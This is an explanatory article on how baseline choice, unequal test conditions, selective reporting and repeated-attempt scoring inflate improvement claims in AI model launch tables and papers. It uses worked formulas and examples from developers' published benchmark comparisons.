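# Baseline choice and inflated improvement claims in AI capability and safety reporting

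## What an improvement claim compares, and how the baseline sets its size

An improvement claim is a statement that a new AI system beats a baseline by some amount on some measure. The baseline may be an older model from the same developer, a competitor's model, a simpler method or a group of people working without the system. It may also be the state of the art, the highest score anyone had reported before the new result. Developers make these claims when they release models, and researchers do when they propose methods.

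Most of these claims rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software-engineering tasks, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. The score also depends on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the test harness (the software that runs the tasks and reads the answers). Two teams can therefore publish different but correct scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

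Developers publish their scores in model cards and system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record to accompany a trained model, giving its intended uses, test data and performance for different demographic groups. The paper's outline has no entry for a competing model. A system card also covers the product around the model, including its safeguards. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised that idea, arguing that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product.

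The documents have grown a good deal since. Anthropic's card for two models it released in June 2026 is 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The documents now routinely include improvement claims. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the following version describes a model that "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". The results table in Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has columns for the new model, its predecessor and three models that Google DeepMind chose from other developers.

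### One score against four baselines

Suppose a new model scores 80 out of 100, and earlier models scored 50, 60, 70 and 78. The new model's developer can state the gain in points, as a relative gain (points gained divided by the baseline's score), or as a cut in errors (points gained divided by the baseline's distance from 100).

| Baseline score | Gain in points | Relative gain | Cut in errors |
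|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| 60 | 20 | 33% | 50% |
| 70 | 10 | 14% | 33% |
| 78 | 2 | 3% | 9% |

The new model is the same in every row, but moving from the strongest baseline to the weakest multiplies its gain by fifteen in points and by more than twenty in relative terms. The choice of unit also affects how large a gain looks. Against the baseline of 70, the same ten-point gain can be reported as "14% better" or "a third fewer errors". This difference between units grows near the top of a scale, where a rise from 96 to 98 is a relative gain of 2% but halves the errors.

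In a table of developers' own figures compiled by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. That is a gain of 2.5 points over the earlier Mythos Preview (77.8), 11.1 over Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (69.2) and 21.7 over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (58.6). On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions), the baseline determines whether there is a gain at all. Mythos 5 with tools scored 64.5, which is 12.3 points above GPT-5.5 but 0.2 below Mythos Preview. Anthropic's launch page describes its own table as a comparison with "other leading models", which would fit almost any choice of models.

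All of these gains are real. The 21.7-point gain is useful to a company that uses GPT-5.5 and is thinking of switching. But it can mislead someone who reads it as a measure of how far the frontier has moved, much as a discount from a "was" price that few people paid can mislead a shopper about the saving.

### What a reported gain consists of

The four-baseline example treats each score as a fixed property of a model. In practice each score also reflects the conditions of its test. Let N\* and B\* stand for the scores that the new system and the baseline would average if one team ran both under shared conditions, with the same attempts, prompt, harness and tuning effort. The developer tests the new system under conditions of its own, which add *a* points, and chance adds an error *e*. The reported score is then

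N = N\* + a + e(N)

The baseline's reported score comes from conditions that cost it *u* points, with a chance error of its own:

B = B\* − u + e(B)

Subtracting one line from the other gives the decomposition:

N − B = (N\* − B\*) + a + u + [e(N) − e(B)]

The reported gain equals the gain under shared conditions, plus the boost the new system got from conditions only it had, plus the amount by which the baseline was underestimated, plus noise. If a new model scores 80 and the baseline scores 70, the ten-point gain might consist of four points of gain under shared conditions, three from extra attempts at each task, two from a poor prompt that held the baseline back, and one from noise. A reader who sees only the two published scores can't tell this case from one in which a better model produced all ten points.

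A weak comparison model enlarges N\* − B\*, and the gain is real, but only relative to a weak model. Unequal testing affects the claimed improvement through *a* and *u*. Both can be negative, for instance when a competitor tuned its own model more carefully than the developers tuned the new system. Developers influence every part of the sum. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the people who present a model usually pick the competitors, often re-score them alongside their own model, and can pick the benchmarks they report.

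Prompting accounted for most of GPT-4o's reported lead over Claude 3 Opus when OpenAI launched the model in 2024. According to *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024), OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. OpenAI had used chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, but the other models in the comparison were tested without it. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so 1.5 points of the 1.9-point lead came from the prompt and 0.4 from the model.

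Even so, the "shared conditions" are a choice. Chain-of-thought prompting helps most models, but Chan notes that Google's PaLM often did worse with it. A comparison of PaLM with a rival would give different results depending on whether both models or neither used it, so N\* − B\* has no single true value until someone specifies the conditions.

Under-measurement of baselines is harder to see because developers often copy their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* takes results for non-Gemini models from their providers' own reports unless it notes otherwise. Those providers had every reason to test their own models well, so *u* may be small or negative there, but the test conditions still differ by unknown amounts. Academic work offers more direct evidence of shortfalls. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compared the baseline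 scores in papers from that field with the scores on record for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method's score was significantly below one that another paper had already published. The same work measures severity by how much of a method's distance to the record disappears when the better published value replaces the reported one. Some of that distance may be luck, since chance will often have raised the best of several published values.

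Chance alone can produce gains as large as those developers announce. On 500 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, from the sampling of tasks. The two-point gain over the baseline of 78 is barely larger than that, although testing both models on the same tasks cancels part of the error. Benchmarks graded by a language model have a similar problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) extracted the headline improvements from papers that use such benchmarks and could place 60 of them on a common scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement was 0.28 points, smaller than every measurement-error floor the study estimated.

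### Choosing among equally valid scores

Noise in scores averages out over many comparisons if nobody chooses among the scores after seeing them. Suppose a rival model has K published scores on one benchmark, all from sound tests and scattered around the same true value μ with standard deviation σ. A developer who wants a baseline then picks the lowest score.

The size of the resulting error follows from a short calculation. Write each score as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and assume the K scores are independent. The highest of K draws of Z lies below some value x only if all K draws do, which happens with probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

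m(K) = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the normal density. The normal curve is symmetric, so the lowest draw has an expected value of −m(K), and the lowest score averages μ − m(K)σ.

For K = 3, the integral is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Most larger samples need numerical integration. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) lists the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws as 1.693 for three draws, 2.326 for five and 3.078 for ten. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) explains that this distance is twice m(K), again by symmetry, so m(K) is about 0.85, 1.16 and 1.54 respectively. The next table applies these values to a baseline with a true score of 78, a standard deviation of 2 points and a new model at 80.

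| Scores to choose from | Baseline lowered by (standard deviations) | Expected baseline | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 76.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 74.9 | 5.1 |

With five scores to choose from, the gain more than doubles, and the developer can give a respectable source for the baseline it used.

Picking the highest of the K scores errs by the same amount in the other direction, overstating the baseline and shrinking the gain. A developer who quotes a rival's best score to be generous therefore also biases the comparison. Averaging the K scores avoids this bias, as does choosing one by a rule fixed before seeing them.

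Selection can also inflate the new system's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several noisy scores overstates typical performance whenever the scores vary at all, whatever their distribution. If a developer runs two identical systems five times each, then reports the best run of one and the worst run of the other, the expected "improvement" is 2.33 standard deviations.

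These figures are upper limits on the error from luck, because they assume that the candidate scores differ only by chance. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that real differences between candidates can only reduce the bias from selection. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula that multiplies the error by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation among scores that reflects true differences. If half of the variation does, the error falls to 71% of the figures above. This reduction offers little reassurance about baselines, because true differences between a rival's scores can come from poor testing. If one score is low because the tester used a bad prompt, a developer who picks the lowest score includes the effect of that prompt in the baseline.

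The previous best score tends to be too high because it was selected for being the highest. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect using a snapshot of the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling, the estimated overstatement of the top score, 79.2%, was 0.9 points. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement. A new model tested once against such a record is compared with a baseline that is slightly too high, though if it sets a new record, its own score has usually benefited from luck too. Scores near the bottom of a leaderboard tend to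 be too low, so comparing the leader with a low-ranked model exaggerates the gap at both ends.

### How baseline inflation differs from contamination and fraud

In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), Gavin Leech and colleagues catalogued practices that distort results but fall short of fraud, and sorted them into three types. Contamination means information from the test reaches the model, most simply when the test questions are in its training data. Cherry-picking means choosing, among options that each look defensible, the ones that make the new system look better. Misreporting means calculating or presenting results in a misleading way.

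Baseline inflation is mainly a kind of cherry-picking. It starts to become misreporting when a document omits test conditions or makes them hard to find. Chan writes that OpenAI's caption for the GPT-4o figures disclosed the chain-of-thought prompt but obscured the fact that the other models were tested without it.

Contamination needs a different remedy from baseline inflation. It raises the new system's score under any conditions, including N\*, so fresh test questions can expose it but running both models side by side will not. A new, secret test does not stop a developer from inflating the comparison by choosing a weak rival or giving its own model more attempts. Xu and colleagues make the same point about selection, which persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise.

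An inflated gain is normally the difference between two correct numbers. Chan considers fraud, where the numbers are false, to be rare, and finds that specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) surveys a family of methods that create artificial examples of a rare class so that a classifier learns to recognise it. Of the 71 empirical studies in the survey, 35 chose the new method's settings, or the amount of resampling, by looking at results on the evaluation data. This leaks information from the test and favours whichever method the researchers tuned most. One study picked its own method's best result from 294 configurations but gave the original SMOTE only two.

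### Why inflation needs no intent

People who build a system spend months with it, so they learn which settings suit it and notice when it isn't working properly. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers look for a bug when their own new method gives a strikingly bad result, but are likely to accept such a result from a competing method. In the decomposition, ordinary diligence with their own method raises *a*, and an ordinary lack of interest in someone else's code raises *u*.

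Buchka and colleagues measured the effect for methods that clean up data from a device that reads chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in later papers whose authors had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers and 64.3% in the later, neutral ones. Because both sets of papers compared the same pairs, general progress in the field cannot explain the drop. The newer methods still won most of the neutral comparisons, so part of the claimed improvement was real. The survey was small and counted wins regardless of their size.

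In the SMOTE literature, 68 of 69 studies that proposed a method reported it as the best overall, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. The one exception was the only study with a preregistered protocol. The survey also describes an independent benchmark of 85 such methods on 104 datasets. The ten best-ranked methods were nearly level, with averages between 0.901 and 0.904 on a common accuracy measure that runs up to 1.

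Some of the gap between first and later tests may have little to do with favouritism. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of methods, each pair built for the same task, and re-tested each method with the datasets, competitors and criteria from the other's paper. Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the datasets changed. Nießl and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise and field of application may contribute alongside bias. A team that develops a method for the data it knows best, and tests it on that data, will tend to report a larger gain than other people can get on theirs.

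## Which model is chosen for comparison, and which are left out

A launch table is the grid of scores that a developer publishes with a new model. One column shows the new model's scores, and the others show scores for the developer's older models, rivals' models or both. The developer chooses which models and benchmarks to include, and each choice can change the size of the announced gain even when every score is correct.

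Anthropic's launch of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, 2026 is an extreme case. The first improvement listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work at the command line. The new model scored 70.6% and its predecessor, Sonnet 5, scored 10.3%, a gain of 60.3 points. Six days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, a more expensive model. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to the launch figures in Andreas Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), so Sonnet 5.5's gain over it is 4.2 points.

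### The developer's own predecessor

Developers have good reasons to compare a model with the one it replaces. Existing customers have to decide whether to switch, and since Sonnet 5.5 costs the same per token as Sonnet 5, the 60-point gain is the one that matters to them. The developer can also run both models on the same software with the same settings, which should keep *a* and *u* small in the decomposition above.

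The comparison is a poor guide to progress in the field, because a developer can report a large gain by catching up with existing models. Opus 5, on sale since July, scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so 42 points of Sonnet's 60-point gain brought the cheaper line up to a level Anthropic already offered at a higher price.

The older model's score can still be unfair when a company runs the tests itself. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 flagship, includes an internal test of whether a model can turn recently discovered browser flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, about a sevenfold gain. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit and reports a score of 11.5% when Sol hit fewer limits. With that score, the gain is a little over threefold.

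Press coverage can narrow a comparison further. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, its flagship at the time, TechSpot reported its score of 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 alongside Fable 5's 42%, a gain of 13.8 points. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) records that Anthropic's own table also included Opus 5, at 52.3%. Opus 5 cost half as much per token as Fable 5.1, which beat it by 3.5 points.

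### The dispute over the Opus 5.5 launch page

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) called the new model "a major step up from Opus 5". Maier lists nine benchmarks for which the page gave both models' scores, and Opus 5.5 did better on all nine. Its score was 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 52.3%, and 67.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 63.6%. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at the command line, where the score rose from 29.0% to 58.7%.

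Maier credits Anthropic with comparing the model to its own predecessor "rather than to some weaker competitor", but he complains that outsiders cannot check either column of scores. Anthropic produced both, and it sells the model in the right-hand one. On the page, Anthropic lists four effort levels, which control how hard the model works on a problem, and says it tested at maximum effort. According to Maier, it does not give the level for the Opus 5 column. The same model can score very differently at different effort levels, so a difference in effort could account for part of the gain.

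Maier also argues that a customer who tests Opus 5 and gets a different score from the published one can't tell whether the published test used other conditions or the service has changed since. Both models run on servers that Anthropic controls, the model adjusts its own reasoning time, and the interface hides the reasoning by default. He adds that public benchmarks can't resolve this, because their questions are easy to recognise. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of holding the old model back, and points out that Opus 5.5 went on sale at a lower price than Opus 5, which counts against that theory.

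Some of the evidence favours Anthropic. The Opus 5 scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Humanity's Last Exam and AutomationBench (a test of office automation) match the ones Marie recorded from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 launch three weeks earlier, so Anthropic did not lower those scores for the Opus 5.5 launch. Opus 5's score did fall on one test, OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), from 75.4% to 74.0%, which added 1.4 points to Opus 5.5's gain over Opus 5. A change in test conditions may explain the drop, since OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for that benchmark in its Fable 5.1 system card.

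The doubled science score also looks less odd when compared with other models' results. OpenAI had no reason to inflate a rival's score, yet it lists Opus 5 at 30.0% on Terminal-Bench Science, slightly above Anthropic's own figure. This is weaker evidence if the score came from Anthropic's testing, as some of OpenAI's Claude scores may have. But in the same table, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% against Fable 5's 21.4%, and Astra scored 64.6% against Sol's 22.4%. Two developers more than doubled their scores within days of each other, so a real improvement in this kind of work seems more likely than an artificially weak baseline.

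Knowing the effort setting for Opus 5 would help, but the test might still be unfair if both models used the same setting. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 did better on coding tests at "high" than at "max". On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, the model spent longer on each attempt at "max" and so fitted fewer attempts into the time limit. Running both models at "max" could therefore lower the older model's score.

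Outsiders did test Opus 5.5. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access for ten business days before release and ran five tasks to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. This work did not check the launch table, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. After the release, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model first of 212 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations. Its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists the cost of the evaluation as $8,708. Opus 5 stayed on sale, so anyone with a similar budget could have tested both models. Maier's argument is too strong if it means that nobody can measure the gain, but it holds for the published Opus 5 column, because only Anthropic knows the test conditions.

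Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra were also available as baselines for Opus 5.5, alongside its predecessor, Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that the new model's scores largely exceeded those of Fable 5.1, which cost 150% more. Anthropic more modestly described Opus 5.5 as "at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work". On Terminal-Bench Science, Opus 5.5 scored 29.7 points above Opus 5, 6.1 points above Fable 5.1, and 5.9 points below the score OpenAI had published for Astra.

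### Which rivals get a column

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) compared the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Meta's previous model, but its scorecard included no Fable model. Whether Meta left out its strongest rival depends on the measure. On version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 to Opus 5's 63.1. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% to Opus 5's 73.7%, so adding Fable 5.1 would have made Meta's 75.4% look better. The older Fable 5 trailed Opus 5 on both. GPT-6 Astra had not been released when Meta published.

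OpenAI's table for Astra has columns for GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 34 rows outside the alignment tests, Sol has a score in 33, Fable 5.1 in 16 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in eight. A rival without a score can't beat Astra in that row, so an empty cell has much the same effect as a missing column.

Many of the gaps have ordinary explanations. Fable 5.1 had come out days earlier, and some of the tests are OpenAI's own. OpenAI also left the Fable models out of three biology and drug-chemistry benchmarks because the models refuse most of the questions. On two other benchmarks, it substituted scores from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It also included benchmarks on which Astra scored lower than a competitor, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

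Google's column shows the problem with comparing models from different price ranges. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. Franzen lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75, less than a thirteenth of the price. Google had launched Flash that same week, so it was an obvious model to include. Astra leads it by 38.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Flash is a budget model, and a reader who takes it for Google's best will misjudge the gap between the two companies.

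### Which benchmarks become rows

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5.5 beat the more expensive Opus 5.5 by 4.2 points, but Opus scores higher on broader measures. Valletta Software's *Best LLM for Coding* gives Opus a score of 58 and Sonnet a score of 56 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Opus scores 167.35 and Sonnet 165.2. Anthropic could have made Sonnet look like the better model by reporting only the Terminal-Bench result, but it presented Sonnet as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus.

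*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on how developers choose which benchmarks to report. It covers 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, seven from the United States and Europe and four from China. Baack et al. extracted by hand every benchmark mentioned in each release announcement. The resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

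Of these benchmarks, 63.2% (about 146) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% (about 89) in a single release. A few were common, such as GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics). Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on how they were presenting their model.

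This fragmentation blocks comparison between developers. Suppose that only developer A highlights a certain benchmark. If A's table omits B's model, readers can't compare the two on that benchmark. If the table includes it, A measured or selected B's score, and B's announcements contain no figure to check it against. If the benchmark appears in only one release, readers can't track even A's own progress on it.

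These percentages probably overstate the overlap, because Baack and colleagues treated most variants of a benchmark as one. Two developers who scored it in different ways still count as sharing it.

Part of the fragmentation is harmless. The dataset includes models that produce images, audio and video, which need their own tests, and developers had little time to adopt benchmarks published late in 2025. The study covers only press releases and company blogs, so its figures describe what developers advertise. Model cards, which it leaves out, may report many benchmarks that the announcements omit.

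Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standardised measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". The data fit that reading, but they can't show that developers hid bad results, because the dataset doesn't include tests that developers ran but never mentioned.

### Four coding scores in one week

Even when developers highlight the same benchmark, their tables may not be comparable. In the first days of September 2026, four developers launched models and reported their DeepSWE scores. Marie lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7% and Fable 5.1 at 67.4%. Read as a leaderboard, these figures put Meta first and Anthropic's flagship well behind.

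Nobody had tested the four models together. Google and Meta reported results from their own tests of their own models and took their rivals' scores from DataCurve's public leaderboard. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 was identical to the one in Anthropic's system card. In other rows, Marie found whole series of Claude scores that were identical in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables, and took this as strong evidence of copying. The new models also ran with different test software, which can change a coding score considerably.

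DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to Vellum. By the formula in the previous section, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. The top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other, so there is little reason to rank any of those models above the others.

Scores for a single model varied much more between tables. Anthropic and Google both listed Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, but Meta listed it at 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table but 50.3% in Meta's, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% in the first and 46.7% in the second. A developer whose new model scored 51% on AutomationBench could have claimed a 24-point lead over Opus 5 by citing Anthropic's score, or a lead of less than one point by citing Meta's. Marie attributes gaps this large to differences in the benchmark's version, test software, tools, budgets or scoring.

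Marie worries about unequal treatment. A developer may run a fresh test of its new model with the newest software, a long search for good settings and the highest reasoning level, but use an older or lower-effort score for the competitor. Marie does not object to all copied scores. Outsiders may not know a rival's best settings, and a developer who runs the rival's model on unfamiliar software may get a worse result than the rival would. Quoting a published score can then be fairer, provided the developer names the source and the test conditions match.

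An outside test from the same month gave a different ranking. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) used private code licensed from companies, so models could not have seen it on the public internet. Fable 5.1, which scored lowest of the four on DeepSWE, came first with 38.8%, and Astra came second. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so the order could easily change with different tasks.

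### GPT-6 Astra against each of its baselines

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The launch table is useful for recalculating Astra's lead because it includes Artificial Analysis's independent index as well as scores that OpenAI produced or collected itself. The next table shows that lead, in points, over each baseline on three of the benchmarks and on the index.

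| Baseline | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | Artificial Analysis index v4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (predecessor) | +42.2 | +20.6 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +12.0 | +2.1 | +6.7 | −4.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +43.2 | +13.4 | +4.2 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +34.6 | +5.3 | +0.4 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | no score | +38.8 | +0.3 | +2.5 |

Astra scored 42.2 points higher than its predecessor on the science benchmark but 0.3 points higher on the independent index. Its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 20.6 points over its predecessor and 2.1 over Fable 5.1. It trailed Fable 5.1 on the index, where all three Claude models outscored it. Vellum concluded that "world's most intelligent" was a claim about OpenAI's own tables.

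The strongest rival varies by benchmark. Fable 5.1 is the strongest on both Terminal-Bench tests and on the index, but the weakest on DeepSWE, where it scored below its predecessor. If developers had to compare a model with a rival's newest flagship, OpenAI would have reported its largest DeepSWE lead, 6.7 points. Compared with Muse Spark 1.3, which has no column in OpenAI's table, OpenAI's model would have trailed by 1.3 points.

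Baseline scores can also change after a launch. In OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row, Vellum and Marie both recorded 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5, and Vellum recorded 57.7% for Astra. The row now lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, Opus 5 at 52.6% and Astra at 57.9%. Astra's lead over Fable 5 has fallen from 15.7 points to 13.4, apparently because OpenAI revised the scores.

Independent scores don't settle the question either, because the two main indexes rank Astra and Fable 5.1 in opposite orders. Astra leads by 1.7 points on Epoch's index (166.51 to 164.82, as quoted by Valletta Software) but trails by 4.5 on Artificial Analysis's. The indexes use different scales, so the sizes of these gaps aren't comparable. Among the models Valletta lists, only Opus 5.5 scored above Astra on Epoch's index, and Anthropic released it later in September. By that measure, OpenAI's claim to have the most intelligent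 model may have been right at the time.

Comparisons that quote an independent index also need to use scores from the same version. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and 53 on version 4.3, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. Comparing Astra's 61.2 on the older version with Opus 5.5's 58 on the newer one would put Astra 3.2 points ahead. The top six entries on version 4.3 are all Anthropic's.

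## Unequal computing budgets at test time

Two models can appear in the same row of a launch table even though one used far more computation on each question. Its developer may have let it reason for longer, run several copies in parallel, or collected 64 answers and kept the most common one. These methods raise the reported score without changing the model, so they add to *a* in the decomposition above.

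A model's effort setting can change its score by tens of points. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with low, medium and high effort settings. *MathArena* (2025) lists its scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, as 48.3% on low effort, 76.7% on medium and 86.7% on high. The developer of a model that scored 80% could have reported a lead of about 32 points over o3-mini on low effort, a lead of about three points on medium, or a deficit of about seven points on high.

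### Scoring repeated attempts

Developers have several ways to turn repeated attempts into a score.

| Score | Attempts per task | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | The only answer is right |
| avg@k | k | The share of the k answers that are right |
| pass@k | k | At least one answer is right |
| maj@k or cons@k | k | The most common answer is right |
| best-of-n | n | The answer that a selector picks is right |

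Averaging a model's score over k attempts reduces noise without changing the expected score. The three methods below averaging in the table can all raise the expected score.

For pass@k, suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, it scores 30% with one attempt per task and 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, with five independent attempts when any success counts. A developer who reported the first figure for an old model and the second for a new one could announce a 53-point gain even if the two models were identical.

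A majority vote usually adds less. On a task with two possible answers and p = 0.6, a vote among five attempts succeeds when at least three are right:

10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.683

If a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.6, taking a vote among its sampled answers raises the score from 60% to 68%. With p = 0.4, the same vote lowers the score from 40% to 32%, because voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. On questions with many possible answers, the right one can win with p well below 0.5, provided the wrong answers are scattered.

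A best-of-n score depends on the selector, which is often a second model that grades the answers. If each of five independent attempts has a 30% chance of being correct, picking at random scores 30% and a perfect selector scores 83%, which is the pass@5 score and the ceiling for best-of-five. That ceiling matters to a programmer whose tests can identify the one working solution out of five, but much less to someone who receives five conflicting answers to a medical question.

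These examples assume that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 30%. If p is 0.55 on half the tasks and 0.05 on the other half, pass@1 is again 30%, but pass@5 is 60%. Pass@k rises more slowly as p grows, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks always gives a lower pass@k than equally hard tasks with the same average p. Voting can even lower the score. If p is 0.9 on half of a set of two-option tasks and 0.3 on the other half, single answers average 60%, but a majority vote of five scores 58%. Readers therefore cannot calculate a rival's pass@k or voting score from its published pass@1 alone.

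### Reported scores against standardized ones

Many of the disputes about the number of attempts concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for correct answers to problems that a program can check. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025, revised 2026), Tu, Wu and colleagues argue that many headline gains from RLVR come partly from better models and partly from unequal test conditions. They re-ran published models with the same answer checker, one family of prompts and matched decoding budgets. Each score is an avg@32, the mean over 32 independent answers to every problem. The runs took about 3,500 GPU-hours.

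The next table gives eight of their 14 comparisons. AIME-24 is the 2024 edition of the competition described above. AMC-23 and Minerva are other sets of quantitative problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Reported score | Standardized score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | AIME-24 | 46.70 (pass@1) | 30.94 | +15.76 |
| STILL-3 | AIME-24 | 39.33 (5 samples) | 31.46 | +7.87 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME-24 | 72.60 (avg@32) | 66.46 | +6.14 |
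| DeepScaleR | AIME-24 | 43.10 (pass@1) | 38.54 | +4.56 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME-24 | 50.00 (avg@32) | 51.56 | −1.56 |
| Polaris-7B | AMC-23 | 89.00 (avg@8) | 93.59 | −4.59 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | Minerva | 47.98 (pass@1) | 39.27 | +8.71 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | AMC-23 | 79.29 (pass@1) | 85.70 | −6.41 |

The reported score was higher in eight of the 14 comparisons and lower in six, with a median difference of 1.3 points in its favour. Polaris and Nemotron each did better than reported on one benchmark and worse on another, which is hard to explain by a consistent attempt to inflate scores.

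Tu and colleagues caution that some differences reflect changes in both metric and budget, and they treat the table as evidence of how sensitive scores are to test conditions. They also describe a recurring pattern in which researchers report pass@k for the trained model but allow the base model far fewer attempts. None of the 14 comparisons fits that pattern, because every reported score is either a single-attempt score or an average. The differences have other causes, including luck, sampling settings, dataset versions, and the prompts and answer readers that the next section covers.

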